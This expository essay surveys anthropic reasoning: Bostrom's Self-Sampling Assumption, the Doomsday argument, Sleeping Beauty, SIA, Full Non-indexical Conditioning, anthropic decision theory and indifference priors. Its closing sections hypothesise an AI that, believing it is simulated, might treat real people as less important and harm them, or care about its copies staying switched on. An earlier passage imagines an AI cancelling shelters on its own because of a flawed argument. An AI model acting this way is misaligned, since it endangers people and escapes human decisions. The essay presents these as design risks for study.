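Bostrom isolates this situation in a case he calls Incubator. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the machine creates one room containing a man with a black beard. If it lands heads, the machine creates two rooms, one containing a man with a black beard and the other a man with a white beard. The rooms are dark at first, and everyone knows the set-up.

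In the dark, a man's credence in heads should be 1/2, because the coin is fair. Then the lights come on and he sees that his beard is black. If the coin landed tails, the only observer has a black beard, so the likelihood of this evidence is 1. If it landed heads, half of the observers do, so by SSA the likelihood is 1/2. Bayes' theorem gives

P(heads | black beard) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/3

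It may seem that the beard is irrelevant, since a black-bearded man exists either way. Bostrom points out that a white beard would have proved that the coin landed heads. If one possible finding would raise the man's credence in heads, the other has to lower it. (He also considers and rejects a rival principle, the Self-Indication Assumption, which would cancel the shift by treating one's existence as evidence for more observers.)

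Now suppose that if the coin lands heads, the machine puts a rock in the second room instead of a white-bearded man. The man in the first room, who knows which room he is in, should then have a credence of 1/2 in heads rather than 1/3, because he could never have found himself to be a rock. So his credence depends on what the second room would contain, even though he knows he isn't in it.

Bostrom leaves open whether the reference class includes such cases as a gifted chimpanzee or a Neanderthal. The borderline cases he lists include people who don't know about the experiment, people who could understand SSA but happen not to think of it, and superintelligent computers. He argues that the class should include people of both sexes and of different centuries, using examples from the philosopher John Leslie in which everyone bets on which group they belong to. This argument gives no reason to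 include rocks, because they can't bet.

### The Doomsday argument

The same reasoning has an alarming consequence when the observers are all humans. Carter discovered this doomsday argument but didn't publish it, and Leslie later set it out in detail. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom compares it to drawing a ball from an urn that contains either ten balls or a million, numbered from 1. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand and the ball is number 7, the urn almost certainly contains ten balls.

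Suppose there are only two hypotheses about how many humans will ever live, 200 billion and 200 trillion. From what is known about asteroids, wars and other dangers, someone gives the smaller number a prior of 5% and the larger one 95%. About 60 billion humans have been born so far, so this person's birth rank, their position in the order of all human births, is about 60 billion. By SSA, the likelihood of having any particular rank is 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion on the second, which is 1,000 times smaller. The posterior for the smaller number is therefore

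(0.05 × 1,000) / (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.98

Credence in the smaller total rises from 5% to 98% based only on the person's place in the order of births.

The prior still matters. In 1993 the astrophysicist Richard Gott published a version of the argument without a prior, and concluded with 95% confidence that between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more humans would be born. Gott used the same method to estimate how much longer Stonehenge would last, based on its age. Bostrom objects that a person who knew a truck full of explosives was heading there would be foolish to use that estimate. Leslie's version avoids this mistake because it starts from a prior based on ordinary evidence.

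The shift also depends on who is in the reference class. Suppose that on the larger hypothesis only the first 200 billion people are much like us, and the rest are "posthumans" with redesigned minds who belong to a different class. Then the likelihood of a birth rank of 60 billion is 1 in 200 billion on both hypotheses, and the posterior for the smaller number is still 5%. Intermediate classes give intermediate results:

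| People in our class if 200 trillion humans will live | Credence that only 200 billion will live |
|---|---|
| 200 trillion | 98% |
| 20 trillion | 84% |
| 2 trillion | 34% |
| 200 billion | 5% |

Leslie thought that little depended on the choice of reference class, because anyone who used an odd class could adjust their priors to suit it. Bostrom's counterexample involves the class of people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA. Suppose these people will die out exactly when humanity does, and someone has a prior of 25% that this will happen before 2100. For illustration, suppose also that survival past 2100 would multiply the total number of humans by 10 but the number who know about the discovery by 100, since that group is so new. The class of all humans then gives a posterior of 77% for extinction before 2100, and the class of people who know about the discovery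 gives 97%. Both calculations use the same prior for the same event, and that prior is supposed to reflect ordinary evidence about extinction, which doesn't change with the class.

The comparison with the urn also has a gap. Someone who draws a ball doesn't know its number until they look, but nobody has ever really doubted whether they were the 60 billionth human or the 60 trillionth. Bostrom looked for a situation in which a person would lack only this information, and tried imagining someone who temporarily believes there are a million species like ours. This person doesn't know their rank among all observers but still knows their rank among humans, so a sceptic can refuse to treat the human ranks as equally likely. Bostrom regards the argument as unproven for this reason, though he thinks none of the easy refutations works.

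### Adam, Eve and the widest class

The widest reference class contains every intelligent observer who will ever exist. Bostrom, in *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, tests it with stories about Adam and Eve, the first two humans. They know that if Eve becomes pregnant, they will have billions of descendants, and if she doesn't, there will never be anyone else. A serpent advises them not to worry about pregnancy. The probability of being one of the first two people is less than one in a billion if there will be more than two billion people, and 1 if there will only ever be two. If the ordinary chance of pregnancy is one half, then by Bayes' theorem Eve's credence that she will become pregnant should be less than one in a billion.

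The serpent's mathematics is correct, given SSA and the widest reference class. Eve couldn't avoid its conclusion by using medical statistics either, even if she had a huge amount of data on pregnancy from beings outside the reference class. The likelihoods differ by a factor of a billion, which is enough to overwhelm any reasonable prior.

In the second story, Adam is tired of hunting. He and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning, and this time their method of conceiving can't fail. The ordinary chance of such a deer is 1 in 10,000. But if no deer comes, there will be billions of people and Adam's early position will be extremely improbable, so he should be about 99.999% confident that a deer will come. In a third story, the couple use the same trick to "choose" the top card of a deck that Adam has already shuffled.

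Bostrom argues that SSA doesn't imply that Adam has psychic powers, even though he seems to have acquired them. We know that many people were born after Adam, so if he had tried his scheme, almost certainly no deer would have come. Adam's confidence would have been rational but mistaken. An early human is in an unusual position, and any probabilistic rule misleads some of the people who use it, like the ten prisoners in red cells who bet on blue.

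This defence removes the apparent magic, but the reasoning can still lead to bad decisions. A variant called UN++ makes the problem more practical, because people might one day be able to carry out the plan it describes. Astronomers warn a future world government that there is a 90% chance of a dangerous burst of gamma rays. The government resolves that if the burst occurs, it will found enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live by 1,000. Under SSA with the widest class, the government's credence that the burst will occur should then fall from 90% to below 1%, as long as it is certain to keep its resolution. An AI that reasoned this way might cancel shelter construction.

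Bostrom replies that anyone who accepts SSA should think it extremely unlikely that such a plan will go ahead. He may be right, but an AI in the government's position would still get the wrong advice. Bostrom finds these results repugnant enough to justify a more general theory, but he admits he has no further argument against someone willing to accept them.

### Observer-moments and the Observation Equation

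Bostrom's new theory in *Observation Selection Theory* divides each observer's life into brief segments called observer-moments. Under the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption (SSSA), a reasoner treats its present observer-moment as a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. For example, if a man with severe amnesia spends two hours in one room and then an hour in another, he should always assign a credence of 2/3 to being in the first room.

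Bostrom suggests that equal amounts of experience might count as equal numbers of observer-moments. If two similar minds ran on computers of different speeds, the mind on the faster computer would then have more observer-moments per second.

The change is meant to let one person use different reference classes at different times. In a longer version of Incubator, each observer spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on. If each hour counts as one observer-moment, there are four if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. If they all belong to one class, the share in which the observer knows he has a black beard is 1/4 for heads and 1/2 for tails. The man who sees his black beard gets a credence of 1/3 in heads, as before. But Bostrom argues that the man could reasonably put observer-moments in the dark into one class and those in which the observer knows his beard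 colour into others, with a separate class for each colour. The likelihood of seeing a black beard, given the class for that colour, is then 1 for either result, so his credence in heads stays at 1/2.

This contradicts the earlier argument that a black beard must count against heads. Bostrom answers that when the lights come on, the man gains information but also loses the indexical information that he is currently in the dark, so he needn't reach his new credence by conditionalizing the old one.

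The answer lets a bookmaker guarantee that the man loses money, which matters to anyone who wants a Bayesian foundation. In the dark, the man's credence in heads given a black beard is 1/3, so he will sell a bookmaker a ticket for 20 dollars that pays 60 dollars if the coin landed heads, with the sale cancelled if his beard is white. If he then sees a black beard, his credence in heads becomes 1/2, and he will buy the ticket back for 30 dollars. He has lost 10 dollars however the coin landed. If his beard is white, he loses nothing on the ticket, but the bookmaker can also sell him a small bet that his beard is black. He loses that bet if his beard is white, and if it is black, his winnings are too small to cover the 10 dollars. Those who use bets made at different times to justify conditionalization therefore have a reason to resist changing reference classes in this way.

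Bostrom's Observation Equation covers any choice of class:

P(h | e) = (1/γ) × Σ P(wₒ) / |Oₒ ∩ O(wₒ)|

Here h is a hypothesis, e is the evidence and o is a possible observer-moment. The sum runs over every o that has e and for which h is true. The world of o is wₒ, and its prior probability is P(wₒ). Oₒ is the reference class of o, and O(wₒ) is the set of all observer-moments in wₒ. The expression in vertical bars is therefore the number of members of o's reference class in wₒ. The constant γ is the same sum over every o that has e, whether or not h is true. Dividing by γ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

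A blog post, *Bostrom's observation equation* (2016), explains the formula as an ordinary conditional probability. The reasoner divides each world's prior equally among the members of a class and treats each share as the prior probability of being that observer-moment. To find the probability of h, the reasoner adds up the shares of the observer-moments that have their evidence and for which h is true, then divides by the total for all observer-moments with that evidence.

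In the longer Incubator case, each world has a prior of 1/2. With a single class, each of the four moments in the heads world gets 1/8, and each of the two in the tails world gets 1/4. In one moment in each world, the observer knows that he has a black beard, so the probability of heads is (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3. With separate classes, these two moments get 1/2 each, and the probability of heads is 1/2. Neither calculation contains a mistake. The results differ because the equation takes the reference class as an input, just as Bayes' theorem takes the prior.

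### Why the narrowest class fails

The tidiest reference class would include only observer-moments that can't tell themselves apart because they have exactly the same experiences and evidence. This would block the serpent's argument that Eve almost certainly won't get pregnant. It also resembles Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics.

Bostrom rejects a reference class limited to observers with the same evidence because it brings back the problem of freak observers. The share of such a class with that evidence is always 100%, so any theory on which at least one such observer exists gives the evidence a likelihood of 1. The theory that the background temperature is 3.1 kelvin would then fit the evidence just as well as the theory that it is 2.7 kelvin.

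*Observation Selection Theory* gives a smaller example. On one theory, two observers have black beards and one has a white beard. On another, one has a black beard and two have white beards. The theories are equally likely at first, and a man sees that his beard is black. Surely this supports the first theory. If all three observers are in his reference class, the likelihoods are 2/3 and 1/3, and his credence in the first theory rises to 2/3. If only people with black beards are in his class, both likelihoods are 1 and his credence stays at 1/2.

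So the class has to include some observers whose evidence differs from the reasoner's, but it needn't include many. Adding observer-moments only slightly different from our own, such as those with a slightly different temperature reading, is enough to deal with freak observers. If the true temperature is 2.7, nearly all the observers in this wider class measure about 2.7. If it is 3.1, the few freak observers in the class are spread thinly over many readings.

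Many possible classes fall between this lower limit and the widest class. Bostrom suggests that differences between members and non-members shouldn't be arbitrary, but he can't define "arbitrary" exactly. He suspects that "there will remain a subjective factor in the choice of reference class". He doesn't find this embarrassing, because he thinks reasonable people can also disagree about ordinary priors. He treats the choice of class as the indexical part of a person's prior, which makes the problem of choosing a class a special case of the problem of priors. His answer to both is that some choices are unreasonable but more than one is reasonable.

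### The robustness test and its use to an AI

Bostrom argues in *Observation Selection Theory Applied* that we can trust good scientific arguments even if the choice of reference class is partly subjective, because they give much the same result for any class a reasonable person might choose.

The case against being freak observers passes this test easily, and so does the standard objection to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's suggestion that the orderly region of the universe around us is a chance fluctuation in a disorderly whole. Small fluctuations are vastly more common than large ones, so if he were right, most observers should see a much smaller orderly region than we do. The objection works if our reference class includes observers who are just like us except that they see a somewhat smaller region, and only a peculiar definition of the class would exclude them.

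Carter's estimate of how many improbable steps led to human intelligence is a little less secure. It relies on comparing civilisations that took different lengths of time to evolve, so it fails if our reference class contains only people who think their planet is about 4.5 billion years old. Bostrom sees no good reason to define the class so oddly.

The Doomsday argument needs a much stronger assumption about the reference class. It counts against a long future only if that class includes people in the distant future, who may have different concerns and even run on different hardware. Bostrom concludes that we are not rationally obliged to accept the argument, though he finds it more persuasive against a future containing vast numbers of people very similar to us. The advice to Adam and Eve fails the test for the same reason.

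The robustness test relies on a judgement about which reference classes are reasonable, and Bostrom admits that we have little independent grasp of what "reasonable" means. He prefers narrower classes partly because the widest one gives strange results, and then counts the Doomsday argument as weak because narrower classes don't support it. Someone who finds the Doomsday argument convincing would start from a different list of reasonable classes. An engineer would have to write such a list for the AI, and the AI's judgements about robustness would depend on it.

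Suppose the list contains the four classes in the table above, and a Friendly AI is advising on a costly network of shelters. The shelters are worth building only if the credence that humanity will end after 200 billion people is above 30%. The narrowest class gives 5%, and the other three give 34%, 84% and 98%. The test correctly shows that the answer depends on the choice of class, but the AI still has to recommend whether to build the shelters.

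The AI could ignore any argument that fails the test and keep its ordinary prior of 5%. This has the same effect as choosing the narrowest of the four classes, and if the wider ones are right, people will go without shelters they need. It could also divide its confidence equally between the narrowest and widest classes, which gives about 52%, but those weights are another prior. Waiting for evidence wouldn't help much. The hospital in the previous section could count how many patients returned, but the birth of the 200 billion and first person would settle this question too late for the decision about shelters.

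The test is more useful when an AI applies it to decisions instead of credences. If the shelters were cheap enough to be worth building at a credence of 2%, the AI would decide to build them under all four classes and wouldn't need to choose between the classes. If they were worth building only at a credence above 99%, it would decide against them under all four. Designers could have the AI run the calculation for each class on their list and refer the decision to people whenever the recommendations differ. Those people might have no better way to choose a class, but the AI would not cancel the shelters on its own because of an argument like the serpent's.

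Such a check would also have to cover the AI's beliefs about itself, since Bostrom leaves open whether superintelligent computers belong in the same class as humans. If an AI put itself in a class of machines, it could be one of the earliest members. The Doomsday argument would then give it reason to expect that few other machines like it will ever exist.

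## Ways to reason about one's own existence without a reference class

Bostrom held that a reasoner has to choose a reference class, and that more than one choice is reasonable. Other writers think it is a mistake to use a reference class, or at least that a good rule should give the same answer whichever class one picks. The usual test for such rules is Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle the philosopher Adam Elga made famous in 2000.

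### Sleeping Beauty

On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the plan, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. What should her credence be that the coin landed heads?

One answer is 1/2. That was her credence on Sunday, and she seems to have learned nothing since, because she already knew she would wake at least once whatever happened. SSA gives this answer if the reference class contains only her own wakings during the experiment. She then assigns 1/2 to heads and Monday, 1/4 to tails and Monday, and 1/4 to tails and Tuesday.

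A problem arises if the researchers then tell her it is Monday. This excludes only the Tuesday waking, so by conditionalization her credence in heads rises to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. But the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. Beauty would then be 2/3 confident that a fair coin that has not yet been tossed will land heads.

Elga's answer was 1/3, and *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) sets out his argument and agrees with it. After tails, Beauty can't tell Monday from Tuesday, so she should give them equal credence. If she learned it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, as for any fair coin, so she should also give equal credence to Monday after heads and Monday after tails. All three possibilities are therefore equally likely, and only one involves heads.

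Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, argues for a credence of 1/3 in heads by adding a Prince, who sleeps in the same room as Beauty and wakes on both days however the coin lands. When the Prince wakes, he is twice as likely to see Beauty awake after tails as after heads, so seeing her awake lowers his credence in heads to 1/3. Beauty has the same information, so it is hard to see why she should disagree with him.

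Neal also shows that SSA gives 1/2 only if the reference class is narrow. If the class includes a thousand wakings by other people, the likelihood of being Beauty during the experiment is 1/1,001 after heads and 2/1,002 after tails, so her credence in heads is about 1/3.

*A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026) reports that most published positions favour 1/3, and adds an argument aimed at followers of David Lewis, who answer 1/2 and accept the jump to 2/3. Suppose Beauty has a lucid dream early on both mornings, however the coin lands. While dreaming she has no evidence about the coin, so her credence in heads is 1/2, and she gives 1/4 to each combination of coin and day. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out Tuesday after heads, which leaves three equally likely possibilities and a credence in heads of 1/3. Even if she doesn't treat the two days as equally likely,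 her credence in heads still falls below 1/2 as long as she gave Tuesday after heads some credence.

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, agrees that Beauty's evidence supports 1/3 but argues that her credence should be 1/2. Because she is about to lose information, Schwarz asks which way of updating would make her later beliefs most accurate, as judged on Sunday. If the coin lands tails, she will hold the same credences on two mornings. Averaging their accuracy gives heads and tails equal weight, which favours 1/2, whereas adding it up would count tails twice and favour 1/3. Ackermans objects that the averaging principle has very counterintuitive consequences in other cases. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, also defends 1/2, and argues that the share of wakings that follow heads is a weight rather than a probability.

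### The Self-Indication Assumption

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), a reasoner treats its own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. It multiplies the prior of each hypothesis by the number of observers who would be in the reasoner's reference class if that hypothesis were true, then applies SSA. Beauty multiplies 1/2 by one waking for heads and by two for tails, and gets 1/3 for heads. If she learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads returns to 1/2, as it should for a fair coin.

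Oddly, adding this second assumption makes the reference class almost irrelevant. Let |C| be the number of observers in the class on some hypothesis, and |D| the number who have exactly the reasoner's evidence. SIA multiplies the prior by |C|, and SSA gives the evidence a likelihood of |D| / |C|:

prior × |C| × |D| / |C| = prior × |D|

Neal shows that the size of the reference class cancels out, as long as the class includes everyone who could have had the reasoner's evidence.

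The Doomsday shift cancels in the same way. In the earlier example, SIA multiplies the odds of 200 trillion total humans rather than 200 billion by 1,000, and an early birth rank divides them by 1,000, so the credence in the smaller total stays at its prior of 5%.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that only SIA can avoid such shifts. One example is a device that will destroy the world if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47. If survival would multiply the number of humans who ever live by 1,000, SSA with a class of all humans gives a credence of about 95% that the number will be 47, while SIA gives 2%. A defender of SSA can avoid this result by leaving future people out of the class, which the paper calls parochial. That complaint is fair if the future people are just like us, but weaker if they are posthumans with redesigned minds.

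Bostrom rejected SIA because of a case he called the Presumptuous Philosopher. In it, physicists have narrowed the possible theories of everything to two, which they consider equally likely. One implies a trillion trillion observers, the other a trillion trillion trillion. They are about to run an experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the second theory a trillion times more probable. If they ran it anyway and the result favoured the first theory by a million to one, the philosopher would still consider the second a million times more probable.

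*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* replies, as does the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, that nobody should be certain of SIA. Someone who gives SIA 50% credence, and otherwise regards the theories as equally likely, has about 75% credence in the larger universe and would change their mind after the experiment. This makes the philosopher in the thought experiment more reasonable, but only because he follows SIA less strictly. The reply also doesn't help a designer who wants to program a single rule.

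Carlsmith's other reply, that SSA is presumptuous too, is stronger. Suppose archaeologists find good evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people lived before us, all of them much like modern humans. A philosopher who accepts SSA would have to tell them that their data are probably wrong, because we would be unlikely to come so late in such a long history.

The Presumptuous Philosopher is also a larger version of Sleeping Beauty. If the researchers woke Beauty a trillion times after tails, the reasoning that gave 1/3 would make her almost certain of tails. Someone who accepts 1/3 but rejects the philosopher's conclusion needs to explain what changes between two wakings and a trillion. A defender of SIA can therefore accept the philosopher's conclusion, though unwelcome, because every known way of avoiding it has worse consequences. This is a reasonable way to choose between theories,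 but it only shows that SIA is better than the rivals considered so far.

Infinite universes are harder for SIA to handle. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* points out that a reasoner who accepts SIA must believe with probability 1 that the universe is infinite, if an infinite universe is logically possible. Bostrom warned about an AI whose prior assigned zero probability to an infinite universe. An AI that followed SIA strictly would make the opposite mistake, and no evidence could persuade it that the universe was finite. It would then have to compare theories that all predict infinitely many observers, and there is no agreed way to do that.

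### Full Non-indexical Conditioning

Neal rejects both SSA and SIA in favour of a rule he calls Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC). The reasoner conditions on the fact that *someone* has all of its memories, down to the name of its kindergarten teacher, but ignores the indexical fact that it is that someone.

In Sleeping Beauty, a fly might crawl up the wall on one morning and down it on the other. Suppose each waking has a chance ε of producing exactly the experiences Beauty is having now. After heads, the probability that she ever has them is ε. After tails she gets two chances, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 2ε − ε². Her credence in heads is therefore

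ε / (ε + 2ε − ε²) = 1 / (3 − ε)

For a person, ε is minute and the answer is 1/3.

The formula gives strange results when ε is large. If wakings differed only in one random binary digit, ε would be 1/2 and Beauty's credence in heads would be 2/5. If her experiences were certain to be identical, her credence would be 1/2. Neal considers identical experiences arguably impossible for a human, but they are easy to arrange for a program by restarting it twice from the same saved state with the same input. Showing the program a dozen random digits would then move its credence in heads from 1/2 to almost exactly 1/3, although the digits have nothing to do with the coin.

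Neal offers another case without amnesia. A sailor tosses a coin to decide whether to have a child with each of two women in different ports or with only one of them. If it lands heads, he has a child only with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. A child of his who knows this plan, but not the order of the cities, should have a credence of 1/3 in being an only child, because the child's birth was certain if the coin landed tails but had a probability of only 1/2 if it landed heads. If the child later learns that their city comes first, their birth was certain either way, and the credence rises to 1/2. Beauty's credence in heads changes in the same way when she learns that it is Monday.

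FNC also removes the Doomsday shift. Whether 200 billion or 200 trillion humans ever live, one of them is the 60 billionth, so the probability that someone exists with that birth rank and all of a given person's memories is the same in both cases.

Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior. Neal replies that a prior reflects beliefs about the world, whereas a reference class has no connection to factual beliefs and expresses at most an ethical judgement. For example, whether people with computers in their brains count as human shouldn't affect the probability that they will colonise the galaxy. If Neal is right, Bostrom can't excuse the subjectivity of the reference class by pointing to the subjectivity of priors.

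The main objection to FNC is that the problem of freak observers comes back in a very large universe. Someone there has the reasoner's memories whichever theory is true, so the reasoner learns nothing from having them. Neal answers that the universe would have to be absurdly large for this to happen. Even if each neuron in a brain stored only one bit, the number of possible sets of memories would have about 30 billion digits, while his generous estimate of the number of observers in the observable universe has only 43 digits. He sets such universes aside at first because he considers reasoning about fantastic situations unreliable.

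Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, finds this unconvincing because FNC itself favours larger universes, which are more likely to contain someone with any given set of memories. FNC therefore leads reasoners towards theories under which they can no longer learn from observation. A prior that strongly favoured smaller universes could prevent this, but the solution would then come from the prior rather than from FNC.

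FNC also has its own version of the Presumptuous Philosopher. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) imagine Alice, who has spent her life in a jail cell and wonders how often life arises on suitable planets. Her prior gives equal credence to each tenfold range of chances, down to some tiny limit, so a chance between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 is as likely as one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Under FNC, her existence alone makes her 99.9% confident that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand.

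They propose to fix this by also conditioning on Alice's having been "selected" from all the observers in the universe. She can then infer little more from her existence than that observers arose at least once. But this brings back the reference class and, with it, the Doomsday shift. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class doesn't affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. Sleeping Beauty is a problem for this claim, because their rule gives 1/2 if the class contains only Beauty's wakings and about 1/3 if it also contains a thousand wakings by other people, even though the smaller class already includes every waking the question is about.

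### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, asks what Beauty should do instead of trying to find the right credence. He thinks the usual arguments for assigning a particular probability fail in such cases. For example, if researchers repeated the experiment many times, the coin would have landed heads in half of the experiments but at only a third of the wakings, and the idea of a long-run frequency doesn't determine which to count.

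Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much should she pay for it? Her credence in heads is not enough to determine the answer. If the coin landed tails, she gets the same offer on both days and will make the same choice, since she has no way to tell them apart. Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, so she considers a single purchase. Evidential decision theory also counts what the act is evidence for, so she considers both. If she adds up her winnings, the highest prices she will pay are:

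| Credence in heads | Decision theory | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (SSA) | Causal | 50p |
| 1/2 (SSA) | Evidential | 67p |
| 1/3 (SIA) | Causal | 67p |
| 1/3 (SIA) | Evidential | 80p |

In the two middle rows, Beauty's credences differ but she acts the same way, so nobody could work out her credence from her bets alone. The last row is a mistake by her own standards, because it counts the second waking twice, once in the credence and again in the winnings. If she pays 75p, she loses 75p after heads and gains 50p in total after tails, an average loss of 12.5p per experiment. On Sunday, she would have wanted to pay at most 67p.

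Anthropic decision theory reaches that price without a credence about which waking this is. The agent uses the ordinary probabilities, here 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails. It then chooses the action that would have the best results if every agent whose decision is linked to its own did the same. At a price of £x, buying has an expected total value of

1/2 × 2(1 − x) − 1/2 × x = 1 − 3x/2

so Beauty should buy below 67p.

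This assumes that she cares about the total gained over both wakings. If she treats the two wakings as separate people and cares about their average welfare, the gain after tails is (1 − x) instead of 2(1 − x), and she should buy only at prices below 50p. She then bets as if she accepted SSA, while an agent who values the total bets as if it accepted SIA. The two measures of accuracy also differed in that one added and the other averaged.

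*Sleeping Kelly* (2025) instead combines the results by multiplying gains and losses, because Beauty bets to make her wealth grow as fast as possible. The strategy she chooses on Sunday then remains best each time she wakes, and no bookmaker can guarantee that she loses money.

Armstrong's approach makes the philosopher who bets on a theory of everything less puzzling. Suppose the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger one contains a trillion. If he is selfish in the sense that leads to SSA-like bets, he should accept only even odds, because he gains nothing when the others win. If he cares about everyone's total welfare, he should accept odds of a trillion to one, because a trillion people collect if the larger universe is real. He can accept those odds without believing that the larger universe is a trillion times more likely.

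The reference class doesn't quite disappear, because an agent who values average welfare has to decide whose welfare to average. If Beauty includes only her own wakings, she pays up to 50p. If she includes ten other people who are unaffected by the bet, she pays up to about 65p, and with a very large population the price approaches 67p. Armstrong points out the parallel with SSA, where a wider class also moves the probability of heads from 1/2 towards 1/3. Neal suspected that choosing a reference class was really an ethical judgement, and here it is, because the agent is choosing whose welfare to count.

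The theory has limits as a replacement for anthropic probability. Armstrong doesn't claim that it is the ideal decision theory, and agents who aren't identical need an agreed way to divide the gains from acting together. A physicist can use it to decide how to bet on a theory, but not whether to believe it. It also relies on ordinary probabilities, which come from a prior. Even so, Tomasik, who had tried to repair FNC, concluded in 2015 that most of his earlier reasoning was partly confused and that one should think of oneself as all of one's copies at once.

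### What an AI designer has to choose

For people, these puzzles are mostly imaginary. An operator can easily pause an AI, erase its memory or run many copies of it, so an AI could face a situation like the Sleeping Beauty problem in ordinary use. Its designers would have to decide how it forms credences about its own position, which decision theory it uses and how it values outcomes for its copies.

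They can't make these choices separately. If one team gave the AI SIA because 1/3 seemed right, and another gave it evidential decision theory so that its copies would cooperate, the result would be the agent that overpays for the coupon. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines how causal decision theory performs when paired with different theories of self-locating belief. Testing the AI's behaviour would not always reveal which combination it had, since two of the four give the same price.

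The choice among these methods could matter a great deal if an AI suspected that it was in a simulation. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that such a suspicion could change what an AI does. The AI would have a reason to do what the people running the simulation would reward, even if no such people exist.

Suppose an AI starts with a 10% credence that somebody is running 99 simulations of an AI in its situation, in addition to the real one. Under SSA, if its reference class includes all these AIs, its credence that it is simulated is 10% × 99/100, or 9.9%. Under SIA, the possibility with 100 AIs gets 100 times the weight, and its credence that it is simulated rises to about 91%. FNC gives the same result as SIA if every simulation differs in its details. If they are all exact duplicates of the real AI, its credence that the simulations exist stays at 10%, and FNC gives no probability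 that it is any particular one of the 100.

An AI with a 91% credence that it is in a simulation might obey rules that it would break at 9.9%. Choosing SIA as a safety measure for this reason would make the AI's good behaviour depend on a false belief if there are no simulations, and *Creating Friendly AI* ruled out that kind of safeguard. The AI might also conclude that the people around it were probably not real and that harming them mattered less.

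Under anthropic decision theory, the AI would ask what all its linked copies should do. By assumption, one copy is in the real world whether or not the 99 simulated ones exist. If the AI cares only about what happens in the real world, the simulated copies make no difference to its choice. If it wants every copy of itself to keep running, it also has to consider that somebody could switch off the simulated ones.

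## Choosing a prior from ignorance, and whether evidence corrects it

Anthropic decision theory doesn't use credences about one's own position, but it still needs ordinary probabilities, which have to come from a prior. One hope is to derive the prior from ignorance using the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal weight. If this picked out one prior for each state of ignorance, it would solve the problem of the priors. Subjective Bayesians instead let people start from different priors and hope that shared evidence will bring them into agreement.

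### The cube factory

Indifference gives sensible results for an ordinary die, assigning a probability of 1/6 to each of the six faces. It causes problems with continuous quantities. In an example by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and nobody knows anything else about their sizes. What is the probability that the next cube will have a side of at most half a foot?

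| What the reasoner treats as uniform | Full range | Range for cubes with sides up to half a foot | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side | 0 to 1 foot | 0 to 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 1 square foot | 0 to 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 1 cubic foot | 0 to 1/8 | 1/8 |

All three rows describe the same cubes, so indifference gives three different probabilities for one event. Schwarz argues in *Simplicity and indifference* that the difficulty is explaining what makes possibilities similar enough to justify equal probabilities.

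The gap can be much wider than it is for cubes. Suppose an engineer knows only that a machine breaks down somewhere between once a day and once every 100 days. If every interval between breakdowns is equally likely, the probability that the machine breaks down more often than once every ten days is 9%. If every rate is equally likely, it is 91%.

### Symmetry and maximum entropy

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that a careful description of one's ignorance could settle such cases. Someone who knows nothing about the scale of a quantity should have the same prior after switching from feet to inches. Only a prior with density proportional to 1/x meets this condition. Under it, the probability of a range depends on the ratio of its endpoints, so 1 to 10 days is as likely as 10 to 100 days. The engineer then gets 50%, whether she thinks in days per breakdown or breakdowns per day.

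This is a real success, but the cube factory is harder because the sides have no lower limit. If the smallest possible side is a tenth of a foot, Jaynes's rule gives a probability of 70% that the side is at most half a foot. If it is a thousandth of a foot, the rule gives 90%, and the figure approaches 100% as the lower limit approaches zero. Many questions have no useful symmetry at all. For example, an AI estimating the probability that a new law will lead to a war has no units of measurement to change.

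Jaynes had another rule for people who know something but not everything. Among all the priors that fit the known facts, they should pick the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

If someone knows only that a loaded die's long-run average is 4.5, rather than a fair die's 3.5, the maximum entropy rule gives probabilities of about 5%, 8%, 11%, 17%, 24% and 35% for the numbers one to six. That seems a reasonable way to use a single fact. With no facts, the rule gives each face 1/6, as indifference does. But for continuous quantities, entropy is defined only relative to a starting distribution, and someone has to choose whether that distribution is uniform over, for example, a cube's side length or its volume.

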